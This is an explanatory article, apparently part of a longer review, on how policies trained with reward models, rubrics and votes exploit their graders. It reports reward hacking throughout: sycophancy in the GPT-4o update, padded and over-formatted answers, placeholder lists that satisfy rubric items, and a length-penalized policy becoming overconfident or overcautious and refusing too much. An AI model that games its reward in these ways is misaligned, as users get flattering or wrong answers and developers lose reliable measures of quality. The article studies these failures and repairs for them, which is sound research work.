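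The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model will score higher both in training and in the test. The expert testers' impressions were more independent of the reward, and they conflicted with the A/B result. The case therefore looks a lot like component exploitation, although OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would show whether the ratings component rose during training.

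### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less harmful habit to one reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a series of models that increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

Responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The difference could have come from the setting's instructions, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. So OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the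 creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is better evidence about a cause than OpenAI gave for the GPT-4o update, because it links a specific habit to a specific reward component. It is weaker than a test that scores the same answer with and without the goblin. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the component may have been rewarding playfulness, as intended, rather than the word itself. The effect on the policy is much the same, since rewarding playful answers also makes the words in them more common.

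The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the creature words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of that data can come from earlier models, so a habit encouraged by one reward can be passed on to the next model.

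That made the habit hard to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. A developer who deletes a faulty component may therefore also have to check any training data produced while it was in use.

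Nothing in the report suggests that the goblins made answers less correct or less useful, so this does not count as component exploitation. OpenAI says a single goblin could be charming, and that the habit did not show up in any evaluation score or training metric. People noticed it because the word is odd. A more ordinary habit, like the "feel free" phrases in Wang and colleagues' medical run, might have gone unnoticed.

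### What voters reward

Public leaderboards offer evidence about many companies' models at once. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. It ranks models from its users' votes with a Bradley–Terry regression, which finds the model strength scores that best predict the winner of each comparison.

In 2024 the site's organizers tried to separate the effect of style from the effect of content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the regression: the difference between the two answers in length, and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then:

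$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ contains the style differences, $\gamma$ contains their estimated effects, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the regression attributes those wins to length rather than to the strength of the models that write long answers. Each style difference is divided by the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra tokens matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but very little between answers of 500 and 520.

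| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. The same increase in lists would give it less than 51%.

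The estimate for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, the estimate for lists picks up some of the effect of length. Omitting another variable could inflate the estimate for length in the same way.

The correction moved some models a long way. These are their ranks before and after controlling for all four features:

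| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest, which suggests that a small model can make up for weaker content with length and presentation. But the regression can't separate padding from useful detail. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. The correction would attribute some of that improvement to style, so a model that explains its reasoning well would rank too low.

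In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some users jokingly ask the chatbot to insult them. Correcting for tone in those conversations would penalize a model for doing what the user asked.

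### The Llama 4 that Meta submitted

If votes respond to style, a company can raise its rank by training a model to appeal to voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, enough for second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and tightened its policies.

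The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena controlled for style. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post embedded in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

If the 32nd place is right, length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Tone probably explains some more, since the experimental version also dropped when Arena controlled for style, emojis and tone together. The rest could come from habits that nobody measured, or the experimental version may have been better at conversation. Meta has not said what reward it used, so the gap can't be traced to a particular reward component. The case shows that a company can gain many places by training for votes, but nobody has shown that the experimental version's answers were less accurate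 or less useful.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues more broadly that unequal access to Arena lets some companies overfit to it. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This helps if early votes were unrepresentative, but it doesn't change voters' preferences.

Those preferences now also influence automated graders. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site began offering rankings in July 2026 from reward models based on millions of its users' votes. Reward models can exaggerate slight preferences in their training data, so a small effect in the votes could become larger in these rankings.

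### From correcting style to checking facts

Arena still corrects for style, but not on every leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search went back to a regression without style correction, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. An estimate of how much people like long answers therefore applies only to the setting it came from.

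In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for a new source of votes, comparisons that interrupt an ordinary conversation. One removes an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Screen position has nothing to do with an answer's quality, so at least its effect on votes is noise that a developer would not want to train on.

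Since July 2026 Arena has also offered a ranking that checks for errors more directly. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that style control and the new ranking address the same worry, that people will choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented. Style control adjusts for presentation, while the new ranking looks for errors. Software extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins on accuracy. When a user turns this ranking on, accuracy counts for 25% and votes for the rest.

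By launch, Arena had labeled more than 2 million claims. About 87% of those in ordinary chat were true. Models that voters liked tended to be only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal". Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 lost the most as Arena gave accuracy more weight. These results compare models, so they don't show how often a voter picked the less accurate of two answers. But they do mean that a developer who trains for votes can't count on accuracy improving too.

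Because Arena's measure averages over claims, it would detect a model that had become less reliable per claim, but not one that made more errors only because it made more claims. This gap matters for rubric training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the policy made more errors mostly because it made more claims.

A length adjustment comes closer to catching that, and at least one developer seems to report one. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks results on the medical benchmark, takes its top entry from the system card for a preview of GPT-5.6. It lists an unadjusted score of 55.6, an average answer length of 1,764 characters, and a best length-adjusted score of 57.0. The adjusted score is higher because the answers are short. Readers can use the two scores to see whether a model earned its result by writing more, but not to learn how the developer trained it.

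### Whether length and formatting are what people want

A developer could respond that if people vote for long, well-formatted answers, a model that writes them is giving people what they want. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, seems to support this. People used a chat application for their own purposes, which occasionally asked them to choose between two replies. A reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

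Scale AI also found that people tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, although hardly anyone wants to wait. It suggests that people take the delay as a sign of careful thought, or that slow replies were better in some way that the regression did not measure. Similarly, people may see a long reply as a sign of effort, or long replies may contain more of what they need. Vote counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

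Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited answers at least partly separate length from content, and people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The raters and questions differed from those in the live votes, but together the results suggest that people like what long answers often contain more than they like length. A policy that pads its answers would then be adding length without improving quality, though this may still work on a voter who doesn't read closely.

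The case for formatting is better. People liked lists in the edited pairs too, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not always format their replies, and o3 rose from ninth to fifth once the ranking controlled for formatting. Whether the adjusted rank is fairer depends on the ranking's purpose. It better reflects what o3 knows, but leaves out how hard an unformatted reply can be to follow.

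Voters can see at once whether an answer is long, friendly and tidy, but checking whether it is right takes work, and many won't know enough to do it. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately noticeably improved language-model judges' ratings, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Asking people a separate question about accuracy will not help much if they miss the error.

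Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations also made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. A patient who reads the long wrong answer about ibuprofen and warfarin may prefer it to a one-line "No" and feel surer of it. That patient's vote for the long answer would count as a success for the model, and the patient would be more likely to take the two drugs together.

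Votes also give a model little reason to admit that it doesn't know. Arena notes that refusing to give an informative response is factual but does badly with voters. Arena's accuracy measure treats an answer with no checkable claims as tied with a truthful answer and better than a false one. The measure has a weight of 25%, so it only partly offsets the voters' preference. That is probably reasonable, since a model that never commits to anything isn't useful.

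A better measure of usefulness would record what people manage to do with an answer. Arena moved toward this in June 2026 with a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The leaderboard uses signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. These signs are less direct than checking whether the task was done, but a tidy layout alone is less likely to affect them than to win a vote.

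Arena originally scored an agent's "steerability" by whether it fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

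## What attempted repairs show about the cause

A repair to a reward also tests an explanation of what went wrong. If a policy writes bad answers because its grader scores long ones higher, discouraging length should improve the policy's answers. If the policy has learned to exploit a fixed rubric, changing the rubric during training should help. If the rubric leaves out serious faults, adding items for those faults should improve the answers.

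### Penalizing length

Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to an otherwise ordinary GRPO run. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and the grader was a recent Skywork reward model. The training reward was:

$$R = R_{\text{model}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The results are averages over four policies trained at each of three settings.

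| Measure | Untrained model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

On TriviaQA, the model answers factual questions in its own words and states how likely it is to be right. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at about the untrained model's level, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the loss. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the repair had worked.

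Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a repair removes one bias and training then exploits another. They suggest that hedging links the two biases here. Hedges add words, and many reward models give hedged answers lower scores, so a policy rewarded for brevity gains twice by dropping them.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but mostly because accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's preference for confident answers influenced the policy more under the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the heaviest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Each policy was tested on 1,000 questions, so most of that width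 must come from differences between the four runs.

The pressure might move to a different trait in another setting. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which the same reward model favored 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation attributed to an official. They also cite a test by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too much. That test did not measure how often a policy without the penalty did the same.

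### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers usually check a repaired reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether the repair will succeed in training, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the answers the policy will write, which may show different patterns from those in the test.

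In the setting they use for the proof, the features of answers are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. If a repair removes the reward for length, the average of any other feature $j$ in the trained policy's answers changes by:

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, j)$$

Here $c$ is the reward's original weight on length, $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient, and the covariance is measured over the starting model's answers. If that model's longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative, and the repair makes the trained policy more confident. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same.

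The quality of the answers changes in the same way. The table shows what one repair could do to four starting models.

| Starting model's longer answers | Quality after the repair | Confidence after the repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | Rises | Unchanged | The repair works |
| Worse, less confident | Rises | Rises | Better answers with a new bias |
| Better, less confident | Falls | Rises | The bias has moved and done harm |
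| Better, equally confident | Falls | Unchanged | The repair has overcorrected |

The repaired reward model would get the same result on the fixed test in all four cases, because the test doesn't involve the starting model.

A second theorem states that a developer can distinguish these outcomes by training one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then comparing the quality and other features of their answers. This follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, but it does show what to measure. They recommend that developers track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison still requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers often lack, and it can't rule out a new bias in a feature that nobody measured.

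### Repairs that pass one test and fail another

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published repairs by using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One repair, from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), subtracts the estimated average score for answers of the same length. When they pooled answers to all the everyday prompts from AlpacaEval, this repair reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

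However, best-of-n and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. A correction fitted across prompts can therefore remove the correlation between length and reward across prompts, which is easiest to measure, while leaving the correlation within each prompt, which affects training.

Two of the corrected reward models chose slightly worse answers than the originals, two chose slightly better ones, and one showed no clear change. On GSM8K math problems, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

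Fein and colleagues tried the other repair, which removes the direction linked to length from a reward model's activations. It improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, and made them worse for the fifth, with a win rate of 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison of the two methods would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases:

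- Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence came from the retests above.
- Twelve reported better answers after the repair but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias.
- Thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

None of the twelve papers reported enough to establish that a repair had removed a bias without creating another, but some repairs may have done so. *ODIN*, for example, separates length from quality in the reward model, and its results are consistent with that outcome.

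Whether a repair seems to work can also depend on the comparison. DPO with Park and colleagues' length term did much better than ordinary DPO when their answers had the same average length. But on TL;DR summaries, when both used a KL coefficient of 0.05, the term lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, while Park and colleagues described it as not significant. GPT-4 was the judge and tends to favor long answers, which may explain part of the drop.

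Many graders are biased toward longer answers, but removing this bias has not reliably made policies better. A grader usually has other biases, and some long answers deserve their higher scores.

### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues tested a different explanation, that a policy learns shortcuts because the rubric rewards the same items at every step. Once the policy has a cheap way to satisfy "well organized", for example, an unchanging rubric keeps reinforcing it on every prompt with that item. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random share of the items out of the reward at each step:

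$$R = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i m_i\, w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if item $i$ counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't, while $w_i$ and $s_i$ are the item's weight and score as before. At least three items count at every step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same items, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

Before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, dropout scales every answer's average lead over the group by the same factor. But it also adds noise, especially when the lead depends on one item. If each item has a 50% chance of counting, an answer that leads by four points on a single item leads by two on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that leads by one point on each of four items has the same average lead but a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning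 of single-item tricks, though they offer this as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

GRPO's division by the spread can also change which answer the policy learns to prefer. In the invented ibuprofen example, the long wrong answer beats the short correct one by 6 points to 5 under the full rubric. If dropout keeps only three of the five items, the short answer wins under five of the ten possible combinations, the long answer wins under four, and they tie under one. In a group containing only these two answers, GRPO gives the winner the same advantage whatever the margin. Dropout would therefore replace a constant push toward the wrong answer with pushes in both directions that nearly cancel out, and the policy would learn to favor the correct answer slightly.

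### How much dropout helped

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. In the medical run without dropout, the reference score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

The table compares the highest reference score in each run with the average over steps 400 to 600. The science runs used ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions with their own rubrics.

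| Share of items dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. The difference persisted when training ran for two full passes through the data.

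In both fields, the best checkpoint without dropout still scored higher than the average late in training with dropout. A developer who can run the reference judge occasionally would therefore do better to stop training near the peak, and dropout is most useful when the developer doesn't know where the peak is.

The answers written late in training without dropout support the idea that the policy had settled on shortcuts. They were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy items about structure but give the reader little information. Every late science answer reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the loss of quality. The policies trained with dropout wrote more varied answers.

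Dropout also helped most on items that require substance. In medicine at step 600, the reference judge marked 31.3% of context-awareness items as met without dropout and 44.0% with half the items dropped. For communication items, the figures were 35.4% and 35.9%.

Nearly every result comes from a single run, which makes the smaller medical gain less certain than the science gain. Yang and colleagues repeated only the medical setting with a half-size model and half the items dropped. The two runs had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the same model without dropout, so one run suggests a gain of three points and the other suggests none. The gain of about two points with the larger medical model could easily be chance. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be chance, and dropout also helped the two smaller science models by two to five points.

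Many rubrics also contain several versions of the same requirement. If two items reward the same property and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped items with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, so the property goes unrewarded half the time. Dropping groups scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping items separately in all six reported comparisons. However, the largest difference comes from the later pair of repeated medical runs, and in the earlier pair, dropping items separately did better.

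Varying the rubric did not stop the decline, so an unchanging rubric was not the whole problem. The training judge kept making the same kinds of mistakes. With half the items dropped, it still over-credited 37.2% of items late in the medical run, compared with 40.4% without dropout. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, a stronger grader made a much larger difference to over-crediting.

### Giving more weight to items that separate answers

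Tyagi and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to items on which the policy's current answers differ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the reward for one answer as:

$$R = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_{i \in c} w_i\,\alpha_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i \in c} w_i\,\alpha_i}$$

Here $C$ is the set of item categories, and $\alpha_i$ is a multiplier that is larger when the answers in the group are more evenly split on item $i$. Because the formula averages across categories, a category with many items counts no more than one with few.

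When Yang and colleagues tried POW3R on their medical task, its late reference score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and it over-credited 42.2% of items. They suspect that POW3R puts more weight on the items the policy is learning to exploit. This is plausible because an item's scores vary more both when the policy begins to meet it and when the policy begins to fool the grader. Items with more varied scores already have a large influence in GRPO, and POW3R increases that influence.

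The result is weak evidence against POW3R itself. RubricHub's items have no category labels, so Yang and colleagues could not balance the categories. They also recalculated the multipliers at every step, whereas the original method smooths them over time. The 1.2-point gap is also smaller than the difference between their two runs with identical settings.

### Adding items for known faults

If rubrics fail because they omit faults, a developer can add the missing items. In *AdvancedIF*, for example, He and colleagues used a fixed set of negative items against self-praise and similar tricks. Such a set works only for tricks that somebody has already noticed, and a policy may find a new one later in training.

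*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by writing new rubric items during training. A language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and writes items based on the differences. For example, the comparison can reveal that the current policy has started adding irrelevant warnings. Training with these items improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The gains can't come only from satisfying a longer checklist, because the tests included AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare whole answers without a rubric.

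*DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar idea to a model that searches for information and writes long research reports. It keeps adding rubric items that reward useful information the policy has found or penalize bad habits in its answers. Like POW3R, it favors items that distinguish between the current answers, but its new items could also penalize a new trick. The resulting model did well against other research systems, but those systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

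### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for omissions before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to attack a rubric and then repair it. In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia would still get full marks.

An attack succeeds if the answer meets every rubric item but a separate quality check confirms that it has a serious defect. The language model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective answer loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items are intact. The process repeats for at most seven rounds.

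They tested the finished rubrics by using them to choose the better of two answers in nine sets of comparisons:

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Attack and repair, without writing out the bad answers | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers that were not meant to fool it | 72.8% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

The full method did best by more than four points, so writing out actual answers and making them deceptive both helped. However, this test used fixed answers, so by Lamparth and colleagues' theorem it can't show which rubric would work best in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also report more direct evidence from training, where their rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three policies.

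The attacker is still a different model from the policy, so it can predict obvious errors from the rubric but may miss habits that the policy develops only after hundreds of updates. Rubric items written during training, by contrast, can penalize a fault only after the policy has developed it.

### Rewriting items that are too vague

Some rubrics contain the right requirement but state it too loosely. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the requirement as met.

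In a test of how often this happens, GPT-5.5 removed everything that satisfied the item in question from 1,000 answers that the judge had credited. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The judges therefore detected some of the removals but missed most of them. Some of the original answers may never have met the item, in which case there was little to remove.

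Their repair works on both the grading and the wording. For each item, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The answer earns only the lowest of the three scores:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\, u_{\text{covered}},\, u_{\text{supported}})$$

A high score for satisfaction can't make up for missing content. Between training stages, the method also uses the policy's recent answers to clarify items. For instance, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the revision keeps the original requirement and makes grading agree better with reference judgments on separate cases.

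Across several models, accuracy on PubMedQA was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher after training with Fan and Yoon's method than after GRPO with an unchanging judge. PubMedQA consists of biomedical research questions with known answers, so measuring this gain doesn't require a rubric judge. Besides making the rubric items clearer, Fan and Yoon trained on altered versions of prompts, adjusted the items' weights, and rewarded answers from which a small model could recover the relevant facts. The results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the gain came from clearer items.

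### Telling excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that over-optimization comes mainly from reward errors near the top of the scale, so a rubric most needs to be accurate in distinguishing excellent answers from very good ones.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, an answer that scores 0.3 below another becomes more than three million times less likely relative to it. Once the policy can write answers that score close to 1, it hardly matters whether the grader ranks the poor answers correctly. But if a top-scoring answer contains a serious error that the rubric doesn't cover, training can make that answer common.

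Very good answers are rare in the starting model's output, so the method collects them from other sources, such as stronger models, and writes rubric items that distinguish between them. In the comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, its rubrics identified the better answer 74.0% of the time, more often than rubrics from direct writing but less often than those from attack and repair. Many of the pairs compared were ordinary answers, so the test may not have measured how well the method distinguishes between very good ones, which is its purpose.

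Measurements from *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which updates the rubric along with the policy, show that rubrics often fail to separate high-scoring answers. In some GRPO groups, every answer had the same score, so the policy learned nothing from them. Of these groups, 95.5% scored 0.8 or above, and only 2.2% scored 0.2 or below. The rubrics had mostly become too easy for the policy, which is a good reason to add harder items during training.

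### Capping each component

Another possible cause is that each component is a useful guide only up to a point. A few headings make an answer easier to read, but adding more eventually makes it worse. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) reports experiments in which policies were trained on combinations of reward models. The point where increasing a component's score stopped helping depended on how the components correlated, so a developer can't reliably set a cap for each one in isolation.

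Their method adjusts the components' weights during training to keep each score within its useful range. In simplified form, the update is:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - J_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is the policy's average score on component $i$, $\theta_i$ is the target for that score, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If headings improve answers only until about half of the answers have them, the target would be 0.5. When 80% of answers have headings, the weight falls and can eventually become negative, at which point the policy loses points for adding more headings.

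An ordinary yes-or-no item limits how much reward one answer can earn, but not how many answers the policy writes in the same way. A target limits that number, so it could have restrained the spread of headers and placeholder lists in Yang and colleagues' science run. Targets make less sense for correctness, which readers want in every answer. If the grader over-credits a correctness item, a target would limit real improvement as well as false credit.

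Capping differs from OpenAI's method of multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores, which stops a high score on one from making up for a zero on the other but sets no upper limit on either. It is closer to the conditional length reward in Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, which also withheld reward for an easy component when satisfying it didn't help.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that keeping the components within their useful ranges improved the results, and they developed a way to search for the components' target values during a single training run. The search requires an evaluation score that stays reliable after the training score no longer is. A developer could also use that evaluation score to decide when to stop training.
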